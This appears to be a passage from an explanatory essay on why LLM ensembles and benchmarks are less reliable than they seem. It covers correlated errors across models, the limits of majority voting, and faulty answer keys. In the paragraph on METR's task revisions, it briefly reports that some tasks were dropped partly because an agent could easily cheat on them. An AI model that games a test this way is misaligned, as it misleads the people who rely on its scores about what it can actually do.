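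Versions from different language models may overlap even more than versions from different people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so using better models may not make their votes more independent.

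*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. With so many shared mistakes, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

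At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable way of recognising that answer would have scored higher than any vote. Proof checkers do this for mathematics, where one valid proof among a hundred failed attempts is enough, but there is no such checker for legal questions.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the paper cites values between 0.1 and 0.3. If the correlation between three equally good forecasters is r, then

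squared error of their average = squared error of one × (1 + 2r)/3,

provided none of them leans consistently too high or too low. Averaging three independent forecasts would cut the typical error by 42%. At a correlation of 0.77, it cuts the error by only 8%. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

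Voting works best on steps that a model usually gets right but occasionally gets wrong. Most of the moves in Towers of Hanoi were like this. Voting helps much less with the one-third of METR's tasks that the GPT-5 agent failed every time, or with a point of law that most models have learned incorrectly.

### Marking errors and scores near 100%

Long tasks need error rates far below 1% per step, but few tests can measure rates that low, partly because doing so takes many trials. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, the same number that the formula for rare failures gives.

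The other reason is mistakes in the test. If the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, a perfect model scores 98%, and a model could score 100% only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. METR points out that with that error rate, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

A model that scores 98% on this test has made no mistakes if its answers differ from the key only where the key is wrong. If it matches every faulty answer and misses another 2% of the questions, its true error rate is 4%. We can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, and adding more questions of the same quality would not help.

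Faulty tests are common even among those researchers rely on. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Agents scored much higher on the remaining tasks. Their stated confidence was also more accurate than it had seemed, because an agent that says it solved a task looks overconfident if its correct solution is graded as wrong.

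METR has had to repair its own tests too. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat. It also added 73 tasks. On the new set, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes, though random variation between runs accounts for part of such changes. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours measured on the new set is unreliable.

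Faulty test questions can also hide a model's real weaknesses, because developers may blame the last few errors on the test and stop looking. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this by removing wrong answers and ambiguous wording from questions in fifteen popular tests. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some simple questions, including primary-school maths word problems. Some failures followed previously unidentified patterns, with models consistently struggling on the same kinds of problem.
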